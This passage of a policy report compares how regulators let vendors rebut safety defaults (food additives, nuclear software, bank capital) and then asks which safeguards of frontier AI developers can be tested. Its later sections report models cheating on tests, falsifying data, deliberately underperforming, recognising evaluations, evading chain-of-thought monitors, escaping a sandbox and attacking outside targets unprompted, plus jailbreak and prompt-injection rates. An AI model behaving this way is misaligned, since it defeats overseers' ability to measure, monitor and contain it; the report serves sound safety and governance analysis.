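Floors on both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. An informal promise wouldn't have achieved this, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would have earned more by adding less safety than it had agreed to. A legal floor makes the promise binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies ask for regulation.

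This model has no hidden differences between vendors, so it can't explain pooling. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product and that firms always comply, which requires that someone can measure safety. The model is still relevant to a uniform requirement on companies that deploy AI systems, because an upstream developer may respond by doing less.

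## How a vendor can earn a departure from the default

Safe vendors have good reason to seek a departure from a pooled requirement, and some rules allow it. A rebuttable default is a requirement or assumption that applies until someone presents acceptable evidence that it shouldn't. The railway standard's entry on machine learning is rebuttable, at least on paper, and so is the EU's presumption that the largest AI models pose systemic risk, but ONR's claim limit currently isn't.

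The value of a right to rebut the default depends on what evidence the assessor accepts, who judges it and which side loses if it is inconclusive. Under a conservative default the vendor usually loses, because the requirement stays until the doubt is gone. Toxicologists and American nuclear regulators have found ways to let vendors depart from a default. Banking regulators also allowed departures, but later withdrew much of that freedom.

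### Dividing by 100

Toxicologists can't test food additives on people to find the harmful dose, so they test animals and leave a safety margin. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two FDA toxicologists, proposed taking a daily dose per kilogram of body weight that hadn't harmed animals and dividing it by 100. Regulators still widely use this factor of 100, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*.

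The safety factor of 100 had fairly casual origins. In FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980), Fitzhugh recalled comparing doses toxic to people with doses safe in animals. His colleague Bert Vos remembered that 100 seemed "so extravagant that you couldn't be wrong by worse than that". Another colleague, Geoffrey Woodard, suggested they had perhaps picked the figure first and justified it second, and Fitzhugh agreed that this was probably part of it. Woodard also remembered a comparison of about 300 chemicals that found an average tenfold difference between animals and people. The toxicologists multiplied this by another ten for safety because ten was a round number.

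Later writers justified the number more systematically. Dourson and Stara (1983) list several reasons toxicologists had offered for it, such as the small number of animals in a test and the possibility that chemicals in the diet reinforce one another. They conclude that most of these reasons can be reduced to differences between species and between people, and report a suggestion to assign a factor of ten to each.

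Splitting the number made it possible to replace part of it. *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors*, 2005 guidance from the United Nations' International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), divides each factor of ten again. One part covers toxicokinetics (how much of the chemical reaches the organ it harms), and the other covers toxicodynamics (how strongly the organ then reacts). If a producer has good data on one part, the assessor uses the measured value and keeps the defaults for the rest.

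The measured value can also be higher than the default, so a producer that investigates may end up with a stricter limit. The IPCS describes 100 as the usual number and does not claim that it is ideal. Data on human differences give a range, so somebody still has to decide whether the limit should protect 90 per cent of people or 97.5 per cent. The IPCS calls this a policy decision.

### Boron with and without the data

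The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used this approach when it revised *Boron and Compounds* (1989) in 2004. In the main studies, researchers fed boric acid to pregnant rats and weighed the fetuses. The EPA took the dose that reduced average fetal weight by 5 per cent and, to be cautious, used the lower end of the statistical range for that dose. This was 10.3 milligrams of boron per kilogram of body weight per day. Under the usual default, the limit for people would have been

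10.3 / 100 ≈ 0.10 milligrams per kilogram per day

The body does not break boron down, and nearly all of it leaves in the urine. The EPA could therefore compare how quickly the kidneys of rats and women remove it. Pregnant rats cleared 1.00 millilitres of blood a minute and weighed 0.303 kilograms on average, while pregnant women cleared 66.1 millilitres and weighed 67.6 kilograms. Rats absorb 95 per cent of the boron they eat and people 92 per cent, so the factor is

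(1.00 × 0.92 × 67.6) / (66.1 × 0.95 × 0.303) ≈ 3.3

At the same dose per kilogram, a woman ends up with about 3.3 times as much boron in her blood as a rat.

To account for differences between women, the EPA used the rate at which the kidneys filter blood in pregnancy. It compared the average rate with one three standard deviations lower, to protect women whose kidneys work very poorly. An earlier method had used two standard deviations. Three studies gave an average ratio of 1.93, which the EPA rounded up to 2. It had no adequate data on how sensitive the fetus itself is, so it kept those two defaults.

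| What the factor allows for | IPCS default | EPA default | Value used for boron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount reaching the organ, animals compared with people | 4.0 | 3.16 | 3.3 |
| Reaction of the organ, animals compared with people | 2.5 | 3.16 | 3.16 (default) |
| Amount reaching the organ, differences between people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.0 |
| Reaction of the organ, differences between people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 (default) |
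| Total | 100 | 100 | 66 |

The new limit was 10.3 / 66 ≈ 0.16, about 50% higher than under the default. For a woman weighing 60 kilograms, the limit rose from about 6 milligrams a day to about 9. The EPA then rounded the limit to one significant figure and published it as 0.2, which raised it by nearly as much as the data had.

The kidney comparison between rats and women slightly raised the EPA's factor, from 3.16 to 3.3. Under the IPCS split, it would have lowered the factor from 4.0 to 3.3. The same evidence can therefore count for or against a producer, depending on how the default factor of 10 was divided.

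Some of the kidney data came from U.S. Borax, a boron producer, and arrived after outside experts had reviewed the assessment. EPA staff reviewed the revised sections, and the agency then asked for another external review. The company paid for evidence in its own favour, which is probably unavoidable, but it did not decide how much weight that evidence received.

### An extra tenfold margin for children

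Congress made the default for pesticides in food stricter in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The Act requires an additional tenfold margin to protect infants and children, so a factor of 100 becomes 1,000. The EPA may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that it will be safe for them. If the data are missing or poor, the extra margin stays and the pesticide maker must accept a lower limit.

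The EPA decides when the data are reliable enough, and opponents can challenge its decision in court. In the 2011 case *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA*, a federal appeals court set aside part of a pesticide order because the agency had not given an explanation that the Act requires. But the court disagreed with the environmental group that brought the case, which argued that the EPA must keep the tenfold margin until it finishes screening chemicals for effects on hormones. The Act requires reliable data but doesn't specify which programme they must come from.

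The extra margin can also overlap with the ordinary ones. EPA's *Determination of the Appropriate FQPA Safety Factor(s) in Assessing Pesticide Tolerances* explains that the agency can often address the risk to the young by basing the limit on harm seen in young animals and applying the usual factors for missing data. Adding an extra tenfold factor would then count the same uncertainty twice. This is a fair reason to drop the extra factor, but it relies on the agency noticing when the ordinary factors don't cover a risk to children.

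### Identical software in every channel of a reactor

A reactor's protection system has several channels that do the same job, so one broken part can't prevent a shutdown. If the channels all run the same program, one mistake in it can disable them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy on such failures in digital systems in 1993.

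*Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, describes how that policy works. The applicant assumes that the software fails in every channel during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and then calculates realistically what would happen. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of performing it, meaning one that the same failure is unlikely to affect. This backup can be of a lower grade than the main system if it is good enough to work reliably. It can also be an operator using a switch, if there is time to act.

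Under the policy, applicants could not argue that a particular failure mattered too little to justify an automatic backup for an important safety system. The staff proposed letting them make that argument with a risk calculation. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on 25 May 2023.

Suppose a plant needs a certain protective function once in 1,000 years. If the software fails, other equipment and the operators still prevent damage to the reactor core 9,999 times in 10,000. The applicant has no convincing failure rate for the software, so it assumes the worst, that the software always fails when needed. The added risk of core damage is

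1/1,000 × 1 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million per year

NRC guidance treats an increase of less than 1 in a million per year as very small, so the applicant has a good case for leaving out the backup. The applicant has shown that the plant can tolerate bad software, and engineers can check this by examining the other equipment, but it hasn't shown anything about the quality of the software.

Dorman calls this a bounding assessment. The NRC's staff trusted it, but not estimates of how often software fails in every channel at once, because there was too little experience to support those estimates. The plant risk models of the time also lacked the detail to compare one software design technique with another. The staff therefore wrote that they could not approve a calculation in which good design made such failures rarer, at least for the most important systems. If experience later justified such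 estimates, they would inform the commissioners before accepting any.

The approved policy keeps the burden of proof on the applicant (Veil, 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*). The applicant must show that a common-cause failure is reasonably prevented, that the plant can limit its effects, or that the risk is not significant. If the risk is significant and the applicant can't show that its other measures are adequate, it must provide the diverse backup.

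The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, also wanted to use risk arguments against a separate requirement for independent displays and manual controls in the main control room. The staff thought this impractical because operators could not take over without those controls when the software failed. The commissioners were more flexible, and Veil's text lets an applicant propose another approach if the plant's design is comparably safe.

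### Why banks lost their operational risk models

Banks must fund part of their business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on minimum capital standards that its members write into national rules. Some of the capital covers operational risk, the risk of losses from failed systems, mistakes, fraud or misconduct.

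In 2004 the Committee let banks either use a simple formula, such as 15 per cent of gross income, or ask their supervisor for permission to use their own model. The model had to estimate the loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000. In principle, a careful bank could earn a lower requirement by using its own model.

Nobody could test that estimate. By the arithmetic for failure-free testing, supporting it at 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 years without a larger loss, but the rules required only five years of the bank's own loss data. Banks filled the gap with other banks' losses and imagined scenarios. Two banks could make different but defensible choices about these and reach very different requirements, and a supervisor had little basis for preferring either.

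The Committee proposed scrapping the models in 2016, citing their complexity and the lack of comparability between banks. When it finalised the decision in December 2017, it added that some banks had lost more than their operational risk capital covered, and that losses from misconduct and poor controls were hard to model. One formula replaced the models. It starts with a measure of the bank's size and income called the business indicator. The charge is 12 per cent of the first €1 billion, 15 per cent of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 per cent of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion therefore starts at

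0.12 × €1 billion + 0.15 × €1 billion = €270 million

The bank's record then adjusts the figure. Its average annual operational losses over ten years, multiplied by 15, give its loss component, and the adjustment is

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component / starting charge)^0.8)

| Average annual losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | €146 million |
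| €9 million | €135 million | 0.83 | €224 million |
| €18 million | €270 million | 1.00 | €270 million |
| €36 million | €540 million | 1.24 | €335 million |

A good loss record still lowers a bank's charge, but only through a formula that every bank can calculate and every supervisor can check. A bank with no losses still has to hold more than half the starting charge. National authorities may also fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU has done. Banks of the same size and income then hold the same capital for operational risk whatever their record, so improving its controls doesn't reduce a bank's charge.

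### The 72.5 per cent output floor

The Committee let banks keep many of their models for other risks, but limited how much those models could lower their capital requirements. Banks weight each asset by its risk, so that a risky loan requires more capital than a safe one. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5 per cent of what the standard formulas would give.

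Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the formulas and €60 billion under its own models. With a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, the formulas would require €8 billion of capital and the models €4.8 billion. The floor raises the bank's risk-weighted assets to €72.5 billion and its required capital to €5.8 billion. A safer bank with the same formula result, but €50 billion under its own models, would also have to hold €5.8 billion. In effect, the floor is a claim limit for banks' models. It is due to be fully phased in by 2028 under the Committee's timetable and by 2030 under the EU's.

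The case against the floor is that it weakens the link between capital and risk. A bank already at the floor can swap a safe loan for a riskier one that the standard formulas treat alike, without changing its capital requirement. The case for the floor is that a model can be wrong in ways that neither the bank nor its supervisor will notice before a crisis, and the bank gains financially if the model underestimates risk.

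Some of the models are much easier to test than those for operational risk. A bank that models its trading losses can predict each day a loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, a supervisor expects two or three larger losses. Ten or more strongly suggest that the model is wrong.

### Penalties for claims without tests

A regulator can punish vendors who make claims they can't support, instead of judging each vendor's evidence in advance. *Inducing Information Provision through Competition Policy* (Corts, 2009, preliminary draft) compares two kinds of penalty found in Canadian competition law, one for false claims and one for claims the firm never tested.

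Suppose buyers will pay a firm 100 more if they believe its product works, a test costs 8, and the firm is 95 per cent sure that the product would pass. The expected penalty for a false claim is also 100. If the firm makes the claim without testing, it expects to keep

100 − 0.05 × 100 = 95

If it tests first and makes the claim only if the product passes, it expects

0.95 × 100 − 8 = 87

So the firm skips the test. The penalty for a false claim would have to exceed 260 before it would run the test, and for a firm that was 99 per cent sure, the penalty would have to exceed 900. The most confident firms are the hardest to deter this way because they don't expect to be wrong. A penalty of 100 for making an untested claim deters both firms, since each knows for certain that it would be breaking the rule.

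Firms have objected that such a rule punishes true statements. Canada's Competition Tribunal accepted a free-speech challenge in a 2006 case, but the government had offered essentially no evidence to defend the rule. The Tribunal rejected another challenge in 2008, in a case where Corts gave expert evidence for the government. American policy is softer because the Federal Trade Commission may consider tests a firm runs after making the claim.

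The model assumes that a test reveals the product's quality with certainty. If no feasible test exists, the penalty can't separate good firms from bad ones, and honest firms of both kinds stop making the claim. That may still be an improvement, because a vendor that can't claim its filter misses one attack in 10 million might instead report how many known attacks it stopped. An assessor can check that number, though new attacks remain untested.

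### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a vendor that knows its product is dangerous a reason to fix it, because the vendor pays if the product causes harm. Nobody has to test the product first. In the barrier example, this incentive failed when the weak vendor could go bankrupt before paying the full damages, and the most severe accidents are the most likely to bankrupt a vendor.

Courts also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, model a court that can see whether a firm took precautions but sometimes misjudges whether its product was dangerous enough to need them. A company with a safe design for a nuclear plant then risks paying damages for omitting a precaution it didn't need, and may decide not to build. Society loses if it would have gained more from the plant than the company would. A regulator can help by judging the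 design in advance and reducing or removing the liability of companies it considers safe.

In the model, complete protection from liability is best when the activity is valuable enough to society; otherwise, approval should only reduce the damages. The model assumes that regulators are right more often than wrong about both safe and unsafe firms. When a claim cannot be tested, a regulator may do little better than guess, and protection from liability would then shelter dangerous firms almost as often as safe ones.

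Compulsory insurance deals with bankruptcy, at least up to the limit of the policy, but the insurer still has to set a premium. In the earlier industry of 60 safe and 40 weak vendors, with expected losses of 1 and 100 a year, an insurer that can't tell them apart must charge each of them at least

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100 = 40.6

If every vendor fitted the barrier, the average would fall to about 4.1. An insurer could therefore offer a discount of up to 36.5 for fitting the barrier, which costs 20. Every vendor would take the discount, including the 60 that don't need the barrier. The insurer has no more information than the regulator had and ends up imposing the same barrier on everyone.

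Insurers do better where claims are common, as with cars, because a few years of records are enough to tell careful drivers from careless ones. They do badly with rare disasters, and worse if one flaw could affect all their customers at once. American law requires the owners of nuclear plants to buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, and it caps their total liability. This makes money available to victims but does little to show which plants are safest.

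### Replacing the claim that nobody can test

The boron producer and the nuclear applicant can both succeed without proving the hardest claim. The boron producer did not have to show that boron is harmless to every fetus, because the EPA gave credit only for what the kidney data supported and kept its other defaults. The nuclear applicant can assume that its software provides no protection and still avoid fitting a backup. In both cases, an outside assessor can check the evidence against a method that the authority has accepted for everyone.

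Outside supervisors also had to approve the banks' operational risk models. But a model replaced the whole standard charge with an estimate that still could not be tested, and each bank chose much of the method itself. More supervisors would not have solved this, because they would not have had more large losses to check the estimates against. The daily trading models show that the problem was what the banks were estimating rather than their use of models.

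The option to depart from the default can be of little use to most vendors. The IPCS notes that suitable data "may be available only rarely" and that the amount often depends on a chemical's economic importance. It also advises against paying for more research when people's exposure is already far below the limit. Producers who expect bad results also have a reason not to investigate. A chemical that still has the default factor of 100 may therefore be dangerous, or it may just be too unprofitable to study.

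## Which safeguards of frontier AI developers can be tested

The boron producer and the nuclear applicant won permission to depart from a default with evidence that an outsider could check. Whether an AI developer could do the same depends on the safeguard. OpenAI published an unusually full set of safety claims on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training the model to refuse harmful requests and respect limits, monitoring its written reasoning, and isolating and encrypting it inside the company.

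An outsider can check a developer's safeguards by running the model and watching what it does, or by inspecting the developer's records, settings and code. This report counts both as tests. Anyone with an account can run the model, but inspection needs the developer's cooperation.

### Filters and refusals against misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs. For a model with Astra's cyber skills, OpenAI requires its own safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems.

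One way to test a filter is to run a fixed set of attacks and count how many succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of OpenAI's attacks, up from 96.23 per cent before. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if one attack in about 480 succeeds, at least one of 15 independent attempts will succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Gray Swan's attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one of 100 would succeed in about 45 per cent of cases. Astra is clearly better than Sol, but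 its failure rate depends on who writes the attacks and how long they persist, which OpenAI does not control.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. In every system they tested, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. But they also found that the expert time needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

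That is good evidence that some AI safeguards can be tested. An assessor can check in a few days whether an expert needs at least six hours to defeat a filter, and a developer with a weak filter can't easily fake the result. techUK, a British trade association, notes in its summary of the report that protection varies substantially between developers. A rule-setter who used this test could therefore set different requirements for developers with strong and weak filters instead of treating them all the same.

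The test can't show that the filter will hold. A fortyfold increase from ten minutes is still less than seven hours, which a determined attacker can spare. The time needed also depends on the tools available. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the effort required can fall even if the filter stays the same. Developers also change their filters, after which an assessor would have to repeat the test.

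Test results for a model on the developer's own computers may not apply to a copy that someone else controls. The institute reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was effective, but that the effect might not last if someone trained the model further.

### Training a model to respect limits

Developers also train models to do what the developer and user want, even when nothing forces the models to. This is often called alignment. OpenAI considers it the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model itself, and claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

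OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and Sol each wrote a new final turn for the tasks, while another model simulated the surrounding software and a monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3, and Sol received 73. Neither received a 4, the grade for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan.

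The monitor raised no grade 4 flags in 54,218 tasks. If it would have caught every case, the arithmetic for failure-free testing puts the true rate at no more than about 1 in 18,000, with 95 per cent confidence. That still allows about 55 cases per million tasks, far too many for a model that can break into well-protected systems. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own engineers, and OpenAI warns that outside use may differ.

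Testers can instead create situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. In one test, OpenAI gave the models Sol and Astra extremely hard security puzzles and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that Astra's result doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in the real world.

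A test by the UK AI Security Institute was less favourable to Astra. The institute simulated difficult security challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and counted how often each model attacked outside software suppliers without being asked. OpenAI reports that Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, and the institute found that Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

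Both tests can show differences between models, but an assessor who saw the results of only one test might draw the wrong conclusion about whether Astra is safer than its predecessors. A comparison of dispositions holds for the situation tested, and nobody has a list of all the situations a model will encounter.

The number of cases also fell, from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500, when the institute's instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. A developer could reasonably ask for credit for such instructions, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80, at 95 per cent confidence.

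### When a model recognises the test

Astra's written reasoning in the British test often included discussion of whether the environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as simulated, the test overstates the real-world danger. The institute hasn't determined whether this is the case, and notes that in earlier incidents other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of the environment were simulated before acting outside their task.

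Evaluation awareness can also make a model look safer than it is. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained the o3 model to reason from written rules against deception. They then ran it through 26 tests, with more than 180 environments, that gave it chances to break rules secretly. The rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the model's reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert rule-breaking fell when the researchers increased this awareness and rose when they reduced it. They couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

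Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days in 2026. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5, and the rate rose to 50.6 per cent at Astra's highest effort setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

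How much could awareness distort a result? Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 41 per cent of tests, whatever their content, the tester will measure

0.59 × 1 per cent ≈ 0.6 per cent

which is too low, but by less than half. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, the tester will measure 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the true rate. Awareness at the level that Astra's reasoning reveals would therefore not ruin a test by itself. The danger is that the model recognises many more tests than it mentions, or recognises exactly those in which it would otherwise have misbehaved.

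Models can tell many tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked where each came from. The score was how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

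*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined whether six models, whose internal activity anyone can examine, recognise tests without saying so. In all six, a simple statistical probe of that activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and the text stayed below 0.19. Test questions also differ from ordinary chat in style, so the probe may partly be detecting style. Still, a tester who finds no mention of a test in a model's reasoning can't assume that the model didn't recognise the test.

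Other evidence suggests that models often behave much the same when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than one percentage point between how often they complied when they thought they were being observed and when they did not. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness stated in a model's reasoning had a limited effect on its behaviour. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra's advantage over Sol grew slightly when OpenAI removed every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test.

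None of these results covers models that recognise a test without showing it in their text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models which learn about tests during training may behave more safely when tested, without mentioning the test. Asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test at the time.

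### One model with three scores

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by measuring what it can do, and models can distort those measurements by cheating. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person, and calls this the model's time horizon. Sol exploited flaws in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up.

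| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but did not consider any of these numbers robust. Running the same tasks more times wouldn't show which number is right, because the disagreement is over what counts as success. Using other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities, METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. That judgement is sensible, but it depends more on what METR already believed than on its own measurement.

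Sol is not the only model that cheats in tests. The Decoder reports that all five models in a British study cheated in cyber tests, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. Cheating makes capability hard to measure, but capability can still be tested because test designers can fix the flaws that models exploit.

METR found some reassurance in Sol's misbehaviour because it was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR writes that a traditional test before release can't determine whether a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

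### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI uses another model as a monitor to read Astra's chain of thought and actions and flag misbehaviour. The claim is that the monitor will detect when Astra starts to do something seriously wrong.

Testers can plant misbehaviour and count how much of it a monitor catches. This works well for ordinary mistakes and for models that do not try to hide what they are doing. According to OpenAI's tests, a monitor that sees only a model's actions can also catch many highly destructive acts. It is much worse at recognising a model that deliberately does poor work, because this looks like a lack of ability.

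In September 2026 OpenAI stated that Astra's monitorability was lower than Sol's. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over what it wrote. The news site Forkast gives OpenAI's measure of this control as 60.9 per cent, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to, including when it deliberately underperformed in a test. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was also "significantly lower" for a monitor that sees everything, not only the reasoning, which is the kind OpenAI uses in practice.

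OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its alignment tests showed fewer violations than Sol's. But in the replay of staff tasks, the monitor used the models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and Astra's reasoning gives less away, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's violations. Its figures for serious misbehaviour were 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, so the true rates would be equal if it caught Astra's misbehaviour only 47 per cent as often as Sol's. A detection gap that large seems unlikely for acts like deleting data, which the monitor can also detect from the model's actions. Astra also did better in the test with the planted target, where an attack is visible whatever the model writes. Even so, METR had warned in June about this combination of fewer detected problems and weaker detection.

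Models' reasoning might become even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which draws on interviews with 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that existing methods largely work well for today's systems.

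A standard could include a testable requirement that developers measure monitorability and report any decline. These measurements could not establish that a monitor would catch a model hiding something on its own initiative, because testers can only plant misbehaviour they have thought of and can't count the cases the monitor missed in use. An outsider would also want to know whether the developer had rewarded the model for reasoning that looks harmless, which could teach it to hide its intentions. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind affected Astra, but an outsider would need training records to check this.

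### Containing agents

Containment is the safeguard most like the Therac-25's turntable interlock. The developer claims that an agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, can't affect anything outside a set boundary. An inspector can check which network connections exist and what permissions the agent has. Testers can then tell agents to try to escape by known routes.

Instructions alone don't count as containment. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains that the institute had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use it.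 The incident is therefore weak evidence of how well a sealed environment would hold. Anyone inspecting the network settings before the first run would have found the open connection, without needing to know how the models would behave.

A sealed environment can still have unknown flaws, and frontier models are now good at finding them. In OpenAI's investigation, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. A test with last year's model is therefore poor evidence that an environment will contain this year's model. As with the Therac-25, a simple barrier provides the best evidence, because an inspector may be able to account for every connection if there are only a few.

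### Securing the weights and promising to pause

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitors. OpenAI reports that it encrypts Astra's saved versions and restricts access to them. An outsider can't verify this by running the model, but an inspector can check the encryption, the list of people with access and the logs, and can hire a team to attempt a theft. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so failing to detect a theft is weak evidence that nobody has a copy.

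Modest claims about a developer's security can be tested in principle, but outsiders mostly lack the access to test them. A claim that even the best-funded intelligence agency would fail to break in can't be tested, for the same reason that a claim that a filter will stop every future attacker can't be.

A commitment to pause is only partly testable. Inspectors can check whether a developer can stop training runs quickly, who has the authority to stop them, and whether the developer has stopped work in the past. OpenAI writes that it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new safeguards until the work complied. Inspectors could use logs to confirm this, but not to determine whether the company would stop for a year while a competitor caught up.

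### Untestable, hard to test or closed to outsiders

For every safeguard, assessors can test a modest claim but not the strongest one.

| Safeguard | What running it or attacking it can show | What only inspection can show | Claim that remains untestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and refusals | Expert time needed to defeat them today | Whether every version in use has the same filters | Nobody will find a new way past them |
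| Training to respect limits | Rates of misbehaviour in chosen situations | What the training rewarded | The model will almost never do serious harm in use |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Share of planted misbehaviour that the monitor catches | Whether training taught the model to hide its intentions, and whether staff act on alerts | The monitor will catch a model that conceals its aims |
| Containment | Whether an agent escapes by known routes | Which connections and permissions exist | No agent will find another way out |
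| Security of weights | Whether a hired team can steal them | Encryption, access lists and logs | The most capable thieves will fail |
| Commitment to pause | Whether work can stop quickly | Who can order a stop, and past decisions | Directors will stop when it is very costly |

Evidence about containment and the security of weights is the easiest to improve, because much of what an assessor needs already exists inside the company, but assessors often can't get access to it. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for only two days and had no access to Sol's. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A developer can't fairly cite such restrictions to claim that its safeguards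 are untestable, just as AECL couldn't make that claim after refusing to show its source code.

Filters can be tested, though with difficulty, if the developer states how much effort it should take to get past them and accepts repeated tests. Alignment and commitments to pause are the clearest examples of safeguards that cannot be tested. More access would help with both, but nobody can observe a model in every situation it will meet, or observe directors making a decision they haven't yet faced. Monitoring falls in between, because it can provide good evidence about a model that reasons openly, but that evidence weakens if the model learns to reveal less. In that case, a developer that relies on monitoring to make up for uncertain alignment has two doubtful safeguards that may fail together.

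## What AI laws and standards require of every developer

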